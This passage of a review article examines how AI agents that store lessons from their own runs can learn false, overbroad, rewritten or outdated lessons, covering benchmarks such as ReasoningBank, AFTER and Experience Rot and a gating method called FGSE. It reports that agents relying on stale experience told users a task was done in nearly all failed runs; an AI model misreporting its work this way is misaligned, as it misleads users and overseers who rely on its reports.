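On WebArena, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points in the default task order, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.23). With three more runs, the gain was 1.4 points and the *p*-value fell to 0.07. In the shuffled orders, ReasoningBank lost an average of 4.5 points. On VisualWebArena, however, it did slightly better when the tasks were shuffled.

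Ye and colleagues also tested giving the agent raw past trajectories as examples on SCUBA. It succeeded 33.2% of the time, more often than with either kind of lesson.

#### Variation between learning runs

The benchmarks cover 12 subject areas in total, such as shopping and maps, so the two methods give 24 comparisons with the no-memory agent. The standard deviation across three runs was higher with memory in 17 of the 24, and more than 50% higher in 11. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, for instance, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank.

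Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If memory had no effect on variation, about 31% of such comparisons, or seven of the 24, would still show a rise of more than 50%. The observed 11 is higher, but not overwhelmingly. The pattern is weaker with the other models, as ReasoningBank increased variation in seven of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and five of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evidence that memory makes results more erratic is therefore moderate for GPT-5-mini and weak for the other two. With all three models, though, runs varied enough to make a single learning run a poor guide. The best and worst runs with ReasoningBank differed by as much as 13.2 points in one area. Repeating runs is inexpensive, as a no-memory run of all 812 WebArena tasks cost about $25.

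#### The hidden easy-to-hard order

The default order follows the tasks' ID numbers. On two of the three task sets that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory solved about 75% of the first tasks but fewer than 40% of those after number 150. The benchmark writers may have started with easy tasks. The default order lets a learning agent collect lessons from successful runs before it reaches the hard tasks. In a shuffled order, it starts storing lessons from hard tasks right away.

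The harm was concentrated in a few areas. On GitLab tasks, the agent scored 53.9% without memory, 59.3% with ReasoningBank in the default order, and about 46% in both shuffled orders. Shopping scores followed the same pattern, while Reddit scores hardly changed. The report gives a no-memory result only for the default order. Task order shouldn't affect the scores of an agent without memory unless its actions on one task affect the next, but a no-memory run in shuffled order would have confirmed this.

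#### A stronger agent to start from

ReasoningBank had reported much larger gains, including a rise from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 WebArena tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ye and colleagues' agent scored 55.3% without memory on a set of the same size. The gains may differ partly because lessons, like hand-written procedures, add less when the model already knows what they contain.

This can't be the whole explanation. In the new tests, GPT-OSS-120B had a much lower baseline of 40.6% and still didn't improve with ReasoningBank. It scored 40.5% with the tasks in their default order and 37.0% in a shuffled order. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.0 points in the default order and lost 1.0 in the shuffled one. The agents also had room to improve, since people solve about 78% of WebArena's tasks.

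### Lessons about actions the agent can't take

Ye and colleagues then read a sample of the stored lessons. Many recommended sensible actions that the environment did not allow. The agent could only use a web browser, but the instructions for writing lessons omitted this, so the model often recommended using an API, an interface through which programs exchange data. The agent retrieved such lessons more often as learning went on. Other lessons advised the agent to ask the user for confirmation, although no user was there to answer. An agent that followed this advice could wait until its time ran out.

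They call the cause underspecification, meaning that the model lacked information about the environment or the task when it wrote the lesson. In one task, a user with jaw bruxism (teeth grinding) asked to see something that could help. The expected answer was a mouth guard on the shopping site, but the agent gave medical advice without opening the shop. After learning that it had failed, it stored a lesson to ask patients for more details before giving medical guidance. That lesson is useless for finding products, though it would be reasonable for a health service.

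Faulty scoring can also produce bad lessons. When a user asked how much she had spent at a shop on a certain day, the agent correctly answered "$0.00". The verifier accepted only "0", so it marked the answer wrong, and the agent then stored advice to look for purchases under other accounts.

An agent can also learn a lesson from a task in which it succeeded by the wrong method. When the map site failed to produce a route, the agent used the haversine formula to estimate the driving time from the straight-line distance, and correctly answered that a university was less than an hour's drive from the airport. It stored this method, and the earlier it did so, the more often it used the method afterwards. One lucky answer could therefore affect the rest of a learning run, which may explain some of the variation between runs.

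To test their explanation, Ye and colleagues gave the model more information when it wrote ReasoningBank's lessons. They added the scoring criteria for the task and a record of which clicks and inputs had failed, and told it not to recommend APIs or user confirmation. Success on WebArena rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second, and stayed about the same in the default order.

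The reported recovery is 31% of the loss. The share depends on the starting point, since an average rise of 2.0 points is 33% of the drop from ReasoningBank's default-order score and 44% of the drop from the no-memory score. The agent still did worse than it did without memory. It also had help that a deployed agent might not get, because the scoring criteria sometimes contained parts of the correct answer. An airline has no such answers to its customers' requests. A description of the possible actions is easy to supply, so any company whose agent writes lessons should include one.

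### Moving procedures to other tasks, roles and models

A memory can also pass a test on familiar tasks but fail when the work changes. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) introduces AFTER, a benchmark that measures this. It has 382 workplace tasks for six technology roles, such as data scientist and project manager, and 22 skills, such as handling PDFs or writing database queries. Half of the tasks are for learning, a quarter for choosing between versions of a skill, and a quarter for the final test. Each task comes with its assigned skills, so failing to find the right skill can't affect the result.

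#### New tasks

Five systems revised human-written skills for PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations, learning from either one task or five. The table shows the change in the share of checks passed, in percentage points, compared with the original skills.

| System | One task: learning tasks | One task: new tasks | Five tasks: learning tasks | Five tasks: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | −1.7 | +0.4 | −2.5 | +8.3 |
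| Hermes | +3.6 | −1.4 | +3.7 | +18.0 |
| Memento | −12.7 | +0.1 | +3.8 | +2.0 |
| Memp | +13.9 | +2.5 | +7.3 | 0.0 |
| EvoSkill | +14.9 | −2.7 | −5.7 | −3.9 |

Results on the learning tasks were a poor guide to results on new ones. EvoSkill improved most during learning but then did worse than the original skills on new tasks. Hermes gained little during learning but 18 points on new tasks. Learning from five tasks helped Codex and Hermes a good deal, but not Memp or EvoSkill. In a separate experiment with four other set-ups, skills based on more varied experience did better every time, although each test had only three new tasks.

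#### New roles

Skills also became specialised for one kind of job. A PDF skill learned from project managers' tasks improved results on their tasks by 11.7 points, and one learned from data scientists' tasks improved theirs by 6.2 points. Swapping the two skills lowered results by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly need summaries from PDFs, while data scientists need the data. An airline might find that a lookup procedure learned from refund requests works badly for group bookings. The finding is a reason to test skills before sharing them between departments, but it covers only one skill and two roles, so it can't predict how much results will drop.

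#### New models

Companies often change models and want to keep their procedures when they do. In the AFTER tests, skills derived from several models' runs reached 73.1% on new tasks across models, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills derived from a single model's runs. Using several models' runs probably makes it easier to separate what the task requires from one model's habits. But the mixed set included runs from all the source models, so the result doesn't show how well a skill works for a model whose runs weren't used to derive it. Skills from weaker models' runs transferred better than those from stronger models' runs, perhaps because the weaker models' mistakes are informative.

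Belikova and colleagues also gave 13 models the same two sets of skills, one written by people and one by a model. With the better set for each model, complete success rose by an average of 2.8 points, ranging from 0.4 to 5.3. Choosing the better set after seeing the results makes these gains look somewhat larger than they are.

#### A long series of related tasks

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well experience carries over within a field. It has a series of 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law, finance and healthcare. After each task, the agent receives feedback and can write or revise skills. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, agents that worked through the series had higher average scores than agents that started each task afresh. The average gain was 0.071 on a scale of 0 to 1.

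The skills themselves contributed little to the improvement. Guan and colleagues added a condition in which the agent kept its earlier work and feedback in its context but couldn't write skills. Across GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in three fields, the average score was 0.469 when the agent did each task separately, 0.585 with the retained context alone, and 0.582 with both the context and skills. Skills tended to help when the answer had to match exactly, while the context alone usually did better on open-ended questions.

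On healthcare questions that required an exact match, GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 32% to 86%, with or without skills. Part of this large gain may have come from having already seen the answer format the verifier accepted.

The tasks in ContinualSkillBench always run from easy to hard, and the earlier ones are designed to teach skills that the later ones need. Given Ye and colleagues' results, the gains look like a best case, and they could shrink or reverse if the tasks came in random order.

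Models also differed in how they organised their experience. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three tested, accumulated more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, because many were too specific to one task. The number of skills in a memory is therefore a bad measure of learning. It is better to compare the agent's results with those it gets from human-written skills on the same tasks. In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), the best automatic method closed about 45% of the gap between having no skills and having human-written ones.

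## How stored lessons become wrong

A memory can raise an agent's success rate and still contain false lessons. Suppose the airline's agent refuses a run of cancellation requests and stores the lesson "Basic economy tickets can't be cancelled". The lesson is false, because any customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking. Then 100 more customers ask to cancel basic economy tickets, and only ten qualify. Without the lesson, the agent serves those ten correctly but wrongly cancels tickets for 27 of the other 90, so it handles 73 requests correctly. With the lesson, it refuses everyone and handles 90 correctly. The success rate is 17 percentage points higher with the lesson, but the agent denies ten customers the refunds that the airline owes them.

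A lesson is accurate if its content is true of the environment and its stated scope is right. Its utility is how much it changes the agent's success rate. The lesson in the example has high utility but low accuracy. An accurate lesson has no utility if the model already had that information.

### Why success rates miss false lessons

Researchers mostly measure how useful stored lessons are. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 systems that create or revise skills. Most of the checks these systems apply before storing a skill are unit tests or a language model's judgement. A unit test can show that a skill worked in a particular case, but not that the skill's stated scope is right. Ding and colleagues found a similar imbalance in 435 works on agents with lasting memory, which focus more on accumulating and retrieving information than on correcting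 or removing it.

False lessons are hard to find by watching an agent's success rate. According to *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026), a single entry rarely changes that rate by more than the chance variation in a few hundred runs. The agents in that study also misjudged which of their lessons were worth keeping. Most memories also don't record how uncertain a lesson is. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises earlier methods for storing each lesson as a single definite entry, however uncertain the observations behind it.

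IBM researchers found a false lesson only because it broke a task that the agent had previously solved. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) had agents write lessons from their own AppWorld runs and merge near-duplicates into guidelines. The method helped overall, raising DeepSeek-V3.2's completion rate on 168 test tasks from 79.8% without memory to 89.3% with all 191 of its guidelines.

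One guideline, which many runs had produced independently, told the agent to keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer items than the page limit. This works only if the agent knows the limit. The agent assumed it was 20, but the default was 5, so it mistook the first page of five items for the last and missed the rest. The researchers rewrote the guideline by hand to tell the agent to set a page limit itself and continue until a page came back empty. The agent then solved the task again. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%, a gain of about four tasks, but Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than five as noise.

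Their system counts how many separate lessons support each guideline. They concluded that this count measures "recurrence, not correctness", though they had expected a well-supported guideline to be safe. The count is weak evidence that a guideline is correct because one model wrote all the lessons and could make the same assumption about page limits every time.

### Lessons drawn from luck

A verifier gives one result for a whole run. Suppose the airline's agent asks for the customer's reason, reads the reservation, apologises twice, mentions a voucher and declines the request, and the run scores 1. The model that writes the lesson has to guess which of these actions mattered, and it may guess wrong and store advice to apologise twice. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

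Comparing runs helps, but chance can make the worse option look better. Suppose an agent can search for flights with either of two tools, where tool A succeeds 80% of the time and tool B 60%. The agent tries each tool once and stores a lesson only if one succeeds and the other fails. Only tool A succeeds in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of these comparisons, and only tool B in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. The agent therefore stores a lesson 44% of the time, and 12/44, or 27%, of its lessons favour the worse tool. If the agent instead tries each tool five times and favours the one with more successes, the share falls to about 18%, and with 20 trials of each to about 6%.

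A lesson that wrongly favours tool B is also hard to correct, because an agent that follows it stops using tool A and collects no more evidence about that tool.

#### An experiment with assigned outcomes

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether models turn chance results into lessons that affect later decisions. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices, each with two interchangeable tools. A log summarised 180 to 365 past runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%.

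For each task, Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools and either succeeded or got a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from this run, using ReasoningBank's published instructions with small changes. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and chose a tool for the next run. Eleven models gave about 90,000 answers in total. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan in advance.

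After the better tool failed by chance, models with the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Models with an irrelevant memory item chose it only 0.4% of the time, although they had the same log and knew about the same failure. The lesson therefore changed the models' choices without adding any evidence. It had this effect only when they also knew of a failure. When the previous run had succeeded, models with the same lesson chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time.

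Not all of these choices were clear mistakes. Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 percentage points with those logs and 18.1 points with the others, where a model could reasonably suspect that the tool was still broken.

The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one failed, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed only small effects. The table shows the other six, along with the results of two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first added a note asking the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand. The second used a single instruction for both successes and failures, which allowed the model to answer that nothing needed to change.

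| Model | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, with "no change" option | Lesson, with note | Irrelevant item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

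Across all 11 models, the note reduced the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%, and the "no change" option reduced it to 3.1%. ReasoningBank's instruction for failed runs is to write "concrete, actionable recovery procedures", which probably encourages a model to recommend a change even when the decision was sound. In three lessons that Nakayashiki prints in full, the advice was to switch to the other tool after an error. That is a sensible fallback, but in the next session the agent applied it when first choosing a tool.

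Lessons from lucky successes did almost no harm. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models chose it again 0.4% of the time when given the lesson and 0.3% of the time when given an irrelevant item.

The experiment covers one lesson that a model reads once. A working agent will rarely have a log of several hundred runs to compare with its lessons, so luck could mislead it more often. However, the 11.6% applies only after the better tool has failed, which it did in 7% to 20% of its logged runs.

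#### Right answers without a method

A run can also succeed without containing any procedure worth storing. *Hippo* (2026) describes a GitLab task that asked which of the user's repositories had more than 100 stars. The model that wrote the lesson could see that the expected answer was "N/A", and it stored advice to answer "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The agent retrieved this lesson for three related tasks whose correct answers were named repositories. It answered "N/A" each time and failed all eight attempts at each task.

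The advice is true, but it is a bad lesson because it leaves out the checking. A later version of the system hid the expected answer from the model and filtered out lucky successes. Its lesson was to open the agent's list of projects, sort them by stars and verify the counts, and the agent then succeeded in all 24 attempts. Because both changes were made at once, the comparison doesn't show which one helped.

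A model can write a bad lesson even when luck plays no part. Ye and colleagues found that this happened when the model didn't know which actions the environment allowed. A model can also make a lesson too broad. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) could sometimes repair such lessons by narrowing their scope.

### Lessons damaged by rewriting

An accurate lesson can become inaccurate when a model revises it. Most memory systems revise their contents regularly, because a memory that only grows fills up with near-duplicates. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) reports the most extensive tests of repeated consolidation. The models had either successful runs or correct solutions to learn from.

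#### Rise and fall

In ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini updated its memory after every four runs. Whatever the memory's size, the model's test score rose until about the twentieth update and then declined through the hundredth, sometimes falling below its score without memory. In WebShop, an agent using memories from Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.64 when they were built from eight examples and 0.20 when they were built from 128, the same as with no memory. A single workflow caused part of the problem by encouraging the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now". Removing that workflow raised the success rate.

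In one series of ScienceWorld memories, GPT-5.4-mini consolidated lessons from 485 runs over 20 rounds, and its average test score fell from 7.45 after the first round to −7.68 after the tenth and −8.66 after the last. The first memory had one lesson about finding organisms at particular life stages, which involves searching rooms, and another about growing plants. An entry in the last memory recommended planting a seed and waiting as a way to do "some life-stage tasks", which looks like a merger of the two lessons. The tenth memory included the advice that "the green box can be the correct destination for a conductive result", a detail that presumably came from one run.

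#### One pass against many

Zhang and colleagues gave models the same runs in two ways to separate the effect of rewriting from the quality of the material. In one-pass consolidation, the model wrote its memory from all the runs at once. In streamed consolidation, it updated its memory after each problem or small batch, as a working agent would. Success on ALFWorld's household chores was 17 to 38 points lower with streamed memories.

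Zhang and colleagues also used ARC-AGI puzzles, which consist of pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. They built a set of these puzzles with known solutions and selected 19 that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. GPT-5.4 then built a memory from those 19 puzzles and their correct solutions. With one-pass memory, it still solved 18 of the 19. With streamed memory, it solved only 10 (53%) after ten rounds. According to the abstract, GPT-5.4 failed 54% of the puzzles, but the detailed results show that it solved roughly that share.

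#### How much of the drop is selection

The way the puzzles were selected probably accounts for much of the fall from 100% to 53%. Zhang and colleagues chose the 19 puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them, and a model usually does worse on a second attempt at tasks chosen this way. When they repeated the experiment ten times, average accuracy was 70.0% with one-pass memory and 55.8% with streamed memory, a gap of 14 points, which is much smaller than in the first experiment.

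They don't report new runs without memory on those 19 puzzles. But in ten runs on a set of 50 puzzles, GPT-5.4 without memory solved an average of 38.6%, or about 19 per run. If the 19 were the ones it happened to solve in one run, it would probably have missed several of them in another run.

A larger group of 33 puzzles gives a better estimate. Over ten runs, GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% of them without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten rounds. The 3.4-point drop after one round could be due to chance. The 20-point drop after ten rounds is well outside the variation between runs, so repeated rewriting did harm the agent's performance, but by less than half as much as the headline result suggests. Even 20 points may be slightly too high, because Zhang and colleagues used the same no-memory runs to select the 33 puzzles. For the same reason, the fact that GPT-5.4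 solved all 33 at least once without memory means little, and comparing that with the 20 it solved with memory exaggerates the loss.

#### Raw episodes as a rival

If rewriting causes the harm, an agent that keeps records of its past runs should do better. On ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues compared three lesson-writing methods with a simple log of past runs. They condensed each run in the log separately and never merged runs. The figures are averages over four repeats.

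| Memory | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 50.5% |
| Log of past runs | 91.1% | 81.9% |
| ACE | 75.3% | 60.4% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 69.1% | 46.4% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1% | 48.2% |

The log did far better than any of the methods that rewrote it. On AppWorld the results were closer, and with Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE beat every version of the log (74% against at most 70%). Skills also did better than cleaned-up records of the same runs on Jiang and colleagues' terminal tasks. Logs grow without limit, so no agent can keep adding them to its prompt forever.

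On the puzzles, GPT-5.4 worked through 400 problems with correct solutions, updated its memory after each one, and then attempted 50 new problems. It solved 43.2% of them with the rewritten memory, 76.6% when it received the earlier solutions unchanged, and 38.6% without memory. In this experiment, the rewritten memory was still slightly better than none, but it had lost most of the benefit of the earlier solutions.

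#### Frontier models that manage their own memory

Zhang and colleagues also let four stronger models decide what to store, revise and delete. The models worked in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding harness, with reasoning set to the maximum. The table shows their accuracy on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
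| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined, though GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its starting point. The declines look somewhat steeper than they are, because the highest of several scores is likely to include some luck. Chance is a weaker explanation for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which each fell 11 puzzles from their peaks. By the end, every model was within five puzzles of its score without memory.

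In tests of seven published memory systems, each system's score fell from its peak in at least one environment, by up to 50 points for ACE on AppWorld. These tests have the same weakness, because a final score can never be higher than the peak. The comparisons with raw episodes and one-pass memory are therefore better evidence that rewriting is harmful.

Prompt length doesn't explain the decline. When Zhang and colleagues filled the prompt with up to 790,000 tokens of other puzzles, accuracy fell by less than 4 points. Rewording the solver's instructions raised accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The most effective instructions told the model to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and ignore any that conflicted with its own reasoning.

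#### Three ways that consolidation fails

Zhang and colleagues identify three ways stored lessons become wrong. One is misgrouping, where a model merges experiences that don't belong together. Their puzzles came from six families, each with its own rule for selecting shapes. When the model had to consolidate after every batch of eight, it regularly combined lessons from different families. When it could keep raw examples, it stored some from all six families, but only after 568 examples.

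Lessons can also become wrong through interference, in which rewriting a lesson removes the conditions under which it applies, so that it misleads the agent on similar tasks. An accurate lesson for the airline might be "If an economy passenger booked more than 24 hours ago, check her insurance before refusing". One revision could shorten it to "Check insurance before refusing", and the next could turn that into "Cancellations require insurance", which is false for business-class passengers. In a series of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, one memory shared across all the tasks so far accumulated overgeneralised lessons about five times as fast as separate memories for each task. A language model labelled the lessons, so the ratio is approximate, but the agent also scored much lower with the shared memory.

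The third is overfitting. When the model saw only one kind of puzzle, its lessons came to describe the examples instead of the underlying strategy. It still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

A further experiment restricted how GPT-5.4 could change its memory at each update. The model again updated its memory after every problem, and the table shows its accuracy after 400 problems.

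| What each update could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons (the default) | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the existing ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the earlier solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Allowing the model to delete lessons but not edit them raised accuracy by about 21 points. With batches of eight problems, the gain was 18 points. Hiding the existing lessons also helped when the model updated after every problem, presumably because it could no longer build on its earlier mistakes, but not with the larger batches. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the first and last rows of their table, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain.

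They attribute the remaining gap between 70.0% and 76.6% to information that the model loses when it first writes a lesson. But the 76.6% comes from solutions written as code. With the same solutions described in words, GPT-5.4 reached 70.4%, almost the same as with the best lessons. The model may therefore lose very little when it first writes a lesson, at least on these puzzles.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish this damage from ordinary forgetting, which removes true lessons. These memories gained false lessons, including procedures that no run had supported, and lost the exceptions that had kept other lessons accurate.

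#### Drift in a skill file

Shi, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-KD*, followed individual rules through repeated edits. In their method, a small model attempts a task, and if it fails, a stronger model attempts the same task. The stronger model then compares the two runs and proposes a change to a skill file, which the method keeps only if the small model succeeds with it. Every change has therefore passed a test, but only on the task that prompted it. When the stronger model couldn't look up why earlier rules existed, three kinds of drift appeared:

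- In case-specific drift, each edit moves a rule towards the latest case. One rule covered how to copy numbers from scanned documents. An edit made the agent keep units, as in "10 mg". A later one made it drop units that the question had already given, such as "(kg)", and another changed the rule again for currencies.
- In skill bloat, the file fills with details of single tasks. A spreadsheet skill grew to 50 rules, some of them about particular cells such as P6:Q6. With access to the edit history, the model covered the same work in six rules.
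- In a destructive update, a new edit removes something useful. A rule with an exact method for calculating tiered bonuses became a general instruction to write executable code. The edit fixed a real failure and weakened the bonus calculation.

The small model averaged 66.8% across five benchmarks with the edit history, 58.7% without it, and 43.5% with no skills. Without the history, the skill files contained 85 rules instead of 38. The extra rules can't be the main cause of the lower average, because the largest loss was on a mathematics benchmark where the file had five rules instead of four. The score there fell from 54.8% to 27.4%. Each score comes from one evaluation, and the mathematics test had only 124 questions, but a drop of that size is unlikely to be chance.

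### Lessons that go out of date

A lesson can also become false when the environment changes, even if nobody edits it. Interfaces already differ in details that an agent might memorise. In the to-do application Todoist, for example, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin et al., 2026) measured the effect of such changes with a simulated calendar, task list and mail client. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail. For instance, the calendar's field for a meeting's participants was `attendees` in one version and `guests` in the other. The changes were silent. If an agent used the old field, the calendar accepted the request, ignored the field and stored a meeting without participants.

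Six models successfully completed one task and then worked on a similar one, on either the same version or the other. In a third condition, they worked only on the second task. The models could find the documentation with one search, but in some tests it gave only the range of a value, such as a priority from 1 to 4, and did not specify which end was highest.

| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
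|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

When the documentation was incomplete, experience was the only reliable source of the answer, so valid experience helped most in this case. Agents without experience had to guess, and they succeeded when the service happened to match their assumptions. Agents with out-of-date experience did 40 points worse than agents with none.

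The results with complete documentation are more worrying because the agents could have found the answer. They failed more than half the time even when the current tool definition in their prompt listed the new field. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that a field had disappeared and used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." Agents without experience searched the documentation in every run where it was the only source of the field names, but agents with experience, whether valid or not, searched it in at most 6% of runs. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

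More experience made agents less likely to succeed following a change. Their success rate was 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three, and 26% after ten.

These agents had the earlier tasks in the same conversation. Xu and colleagues also tested stored memories, using tasks that required information from earlier ones. Outdated experience lowered success by 53 points when it was in the conversation and by 20 to 30 points when it was in a memory file, retrieved notes or a skill. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files recorded the old field or value. The agents usually remembered the right content, such as who should attend the meeting, and got only the interface wrong.

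Announcing that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling agents to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch raised it to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but took more than twice as many model calls. Qwen3.8-Flash read back its results without being told to and nearly always recovered.

The experiment made one silent change at a time to small, artificial services, and it didn't include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Its results are probably close to the worst case, because real services reject some outdated requests with an error, which gives the agent a reason to check again.

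Changes that an agent can see do less damage. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a large company whose departments keep renaming, splitting, merging and retiring their tools. It has 1,588 tasks in 42 fields and six successive versions of the tools. All four skill-learning methods tested beat an agent without skills on the first version, but one of them, AutoSkill, did worse than that agent on the third and fifth versions.

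They also gave agents the same initial skill library and handled it in three ways as the tools changed. The table shows average success rates on the later versions.

| Skill library | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 33.9% | 39.6% |
| Rebuilt for each version | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| Updated only where needed | 36.8% | 40.8% |

Agents scored 1 to 3 points lower when their library was left unchanged than when it was updated, a much smaller loss than silent changes caused. The design of the benchmark explains some of the difference. Old tools often remained available alongside new ones, every task could still be completed, and the agent could search the current list of tools. Success rates were also low throughout, which left less room for a drop. Other visible changes have had larger effects. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents with stored workflows lost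 11 to 14 points when a website's interface changed but the tasks stayed the same.

With GPT-5.5, rebuilding the library did no better than leaving it unchanged, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it did only slightly better. This fits the evidence on rewriting, since a rebuild discards lessons that are still accurate along with those that aren't.

A change of policy may be harder for an agent to notice than a change of tools. If the airline shortened its free cancellation period from 24 hours to 12, `cancel_reservation` would keep the same name and arguments and still execute every call. An agent with the stored lesson "Customers may cancel within 24 hours" could cancel a booking made 18 hours earlier, receive a normal response and tell the customer that her refund was on its way.

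## Keeping stored lessons accurate

An airline whose agent learns from its own runs can deal with a false lesson by testing it before the agent stores it, letting the agent check it before acting on it, or withdrawing it once it stops being true.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

*When Should Agents Remember?*, from November 2026, first examined the effects of untested lessons. After each task, an agent wrote a free-form lesson. The researchers then ran the agent with and without the lesson on the original task, new tasks of the same kind, similar-looking tasks that shouldn't trigger the lesson, and tasks the agent had solved before. Many lessons helped on new tasks of the same kind but did harm on the similar-looking ones. Lessons that didn't state when they applied did more harm than specific ones. Errors accumulated as the agent stored more lessons, especially when a lesson only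 had to improve performance on its original task to be stored.

The proposed remedy, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), treats a lesson as a hypothesis with four parts. If the airline's agent has just refused several basic economy customers, it might propose this one:

- Precondition: the customer asks to cancel a basic economy ticket.
- Behaviour: decline the request.
- Expected effect: the reservation stays active.
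- Verifier: the usual check of the final database.

FGSE adds the lesson to the agent's memory temporarily and tries it on three sets of cases. By default there are 8 target cases, where the lesson should help, 16 counterexample cases, chosen to expose a lesson that is too broad, and 16 regression cases, which the agent already solves. The counterexamples include requests at the edge of the precondition and requests that resemble the target cases but need different behaviour. FGSE compares the agent's scores with and without the lesson and applies this rule:

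Store the lesson ⇔ *G* ≥ *η* and *F* ≤ *δ* and *D* ≤ *β*

*G* is the average gain on the target cases. *F* is the share of counterexamples in which the lesson lowers the score or its expected effect doesn't occur. *D* is the average loss on the regression cases, with any improvements counted as zero. The default limits are a gain of at least 3 percentage points, failures on at most 5% of counterexamples, and a loss of at most 1 point.

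If a lesson helps on the target cases but breaks one of the other limits, FGSE rewrites its precondition once, provided a narrower one would separate the lesson's failures from its successes. It then tests the revised lesson on a new set of cases.

Suppose the airline uses 20 counterexamples and sets the limit at 10%. The lesson above fails 3 of them, or 15%, because two of the customers booked that morning and a third has insurance that covers her illness, so FGSE rejects it. The narrowed version applies only to uninsured tickets bought more than 24 hours ago. It fails 1 of 20 new cases, in which the airline has cancelled the flight, and this 5% failure rate is within the limit. If the narrowed version also meets the other two limits, the agent stores it, although it is still false for every customer whose flight the airline cancels.

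#### How little 20 cases can show

One failure in 20 is also a very rough estimate. If the lesson's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing at most one failure is

(1 − *p*)²⁰ + 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹,

which falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 22%. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 22% (a one-sided 95% bound), more than twice the airline's limit. A lesson with a true rate of 15% would pass this test about 40% of the time.

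FGSE's default settings are stricter, since one failure in 16 cases is 6.25%, which exceeds the 5% limit. But even no failures in 16 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of 17%. Ruling out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 cases without a failure.

A strict test can also reject harmless lessons, because agents sometimes fail at random. If an agent has a 5% chance of failing each case it usually solves, it will fail at least one of 16 such cases in 56% of tests, even if the lesson has no effect. FGSE can reduce this problem by repeating each case and using the same random seeds with and without the lesson. *When Should Agents Remember?* also derives a version of the rule that applies the limits to confidence bounds, but the main rule uses the observed rates.

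#### Results and cost

With DeepSeek-V3.1, an agent using FGSE solved 39.8% of WebArena's tasks, compared with 26.4% for the version of ACE that learns as it works. On AppWorld, FGSE averaged 78.8% and ACE averaged 68.2%. Comparing FGSE with versions that lack some of its parts is more informative. In the table, a harmful lesson is one that lowered results on held-out cases after the agent stored it.

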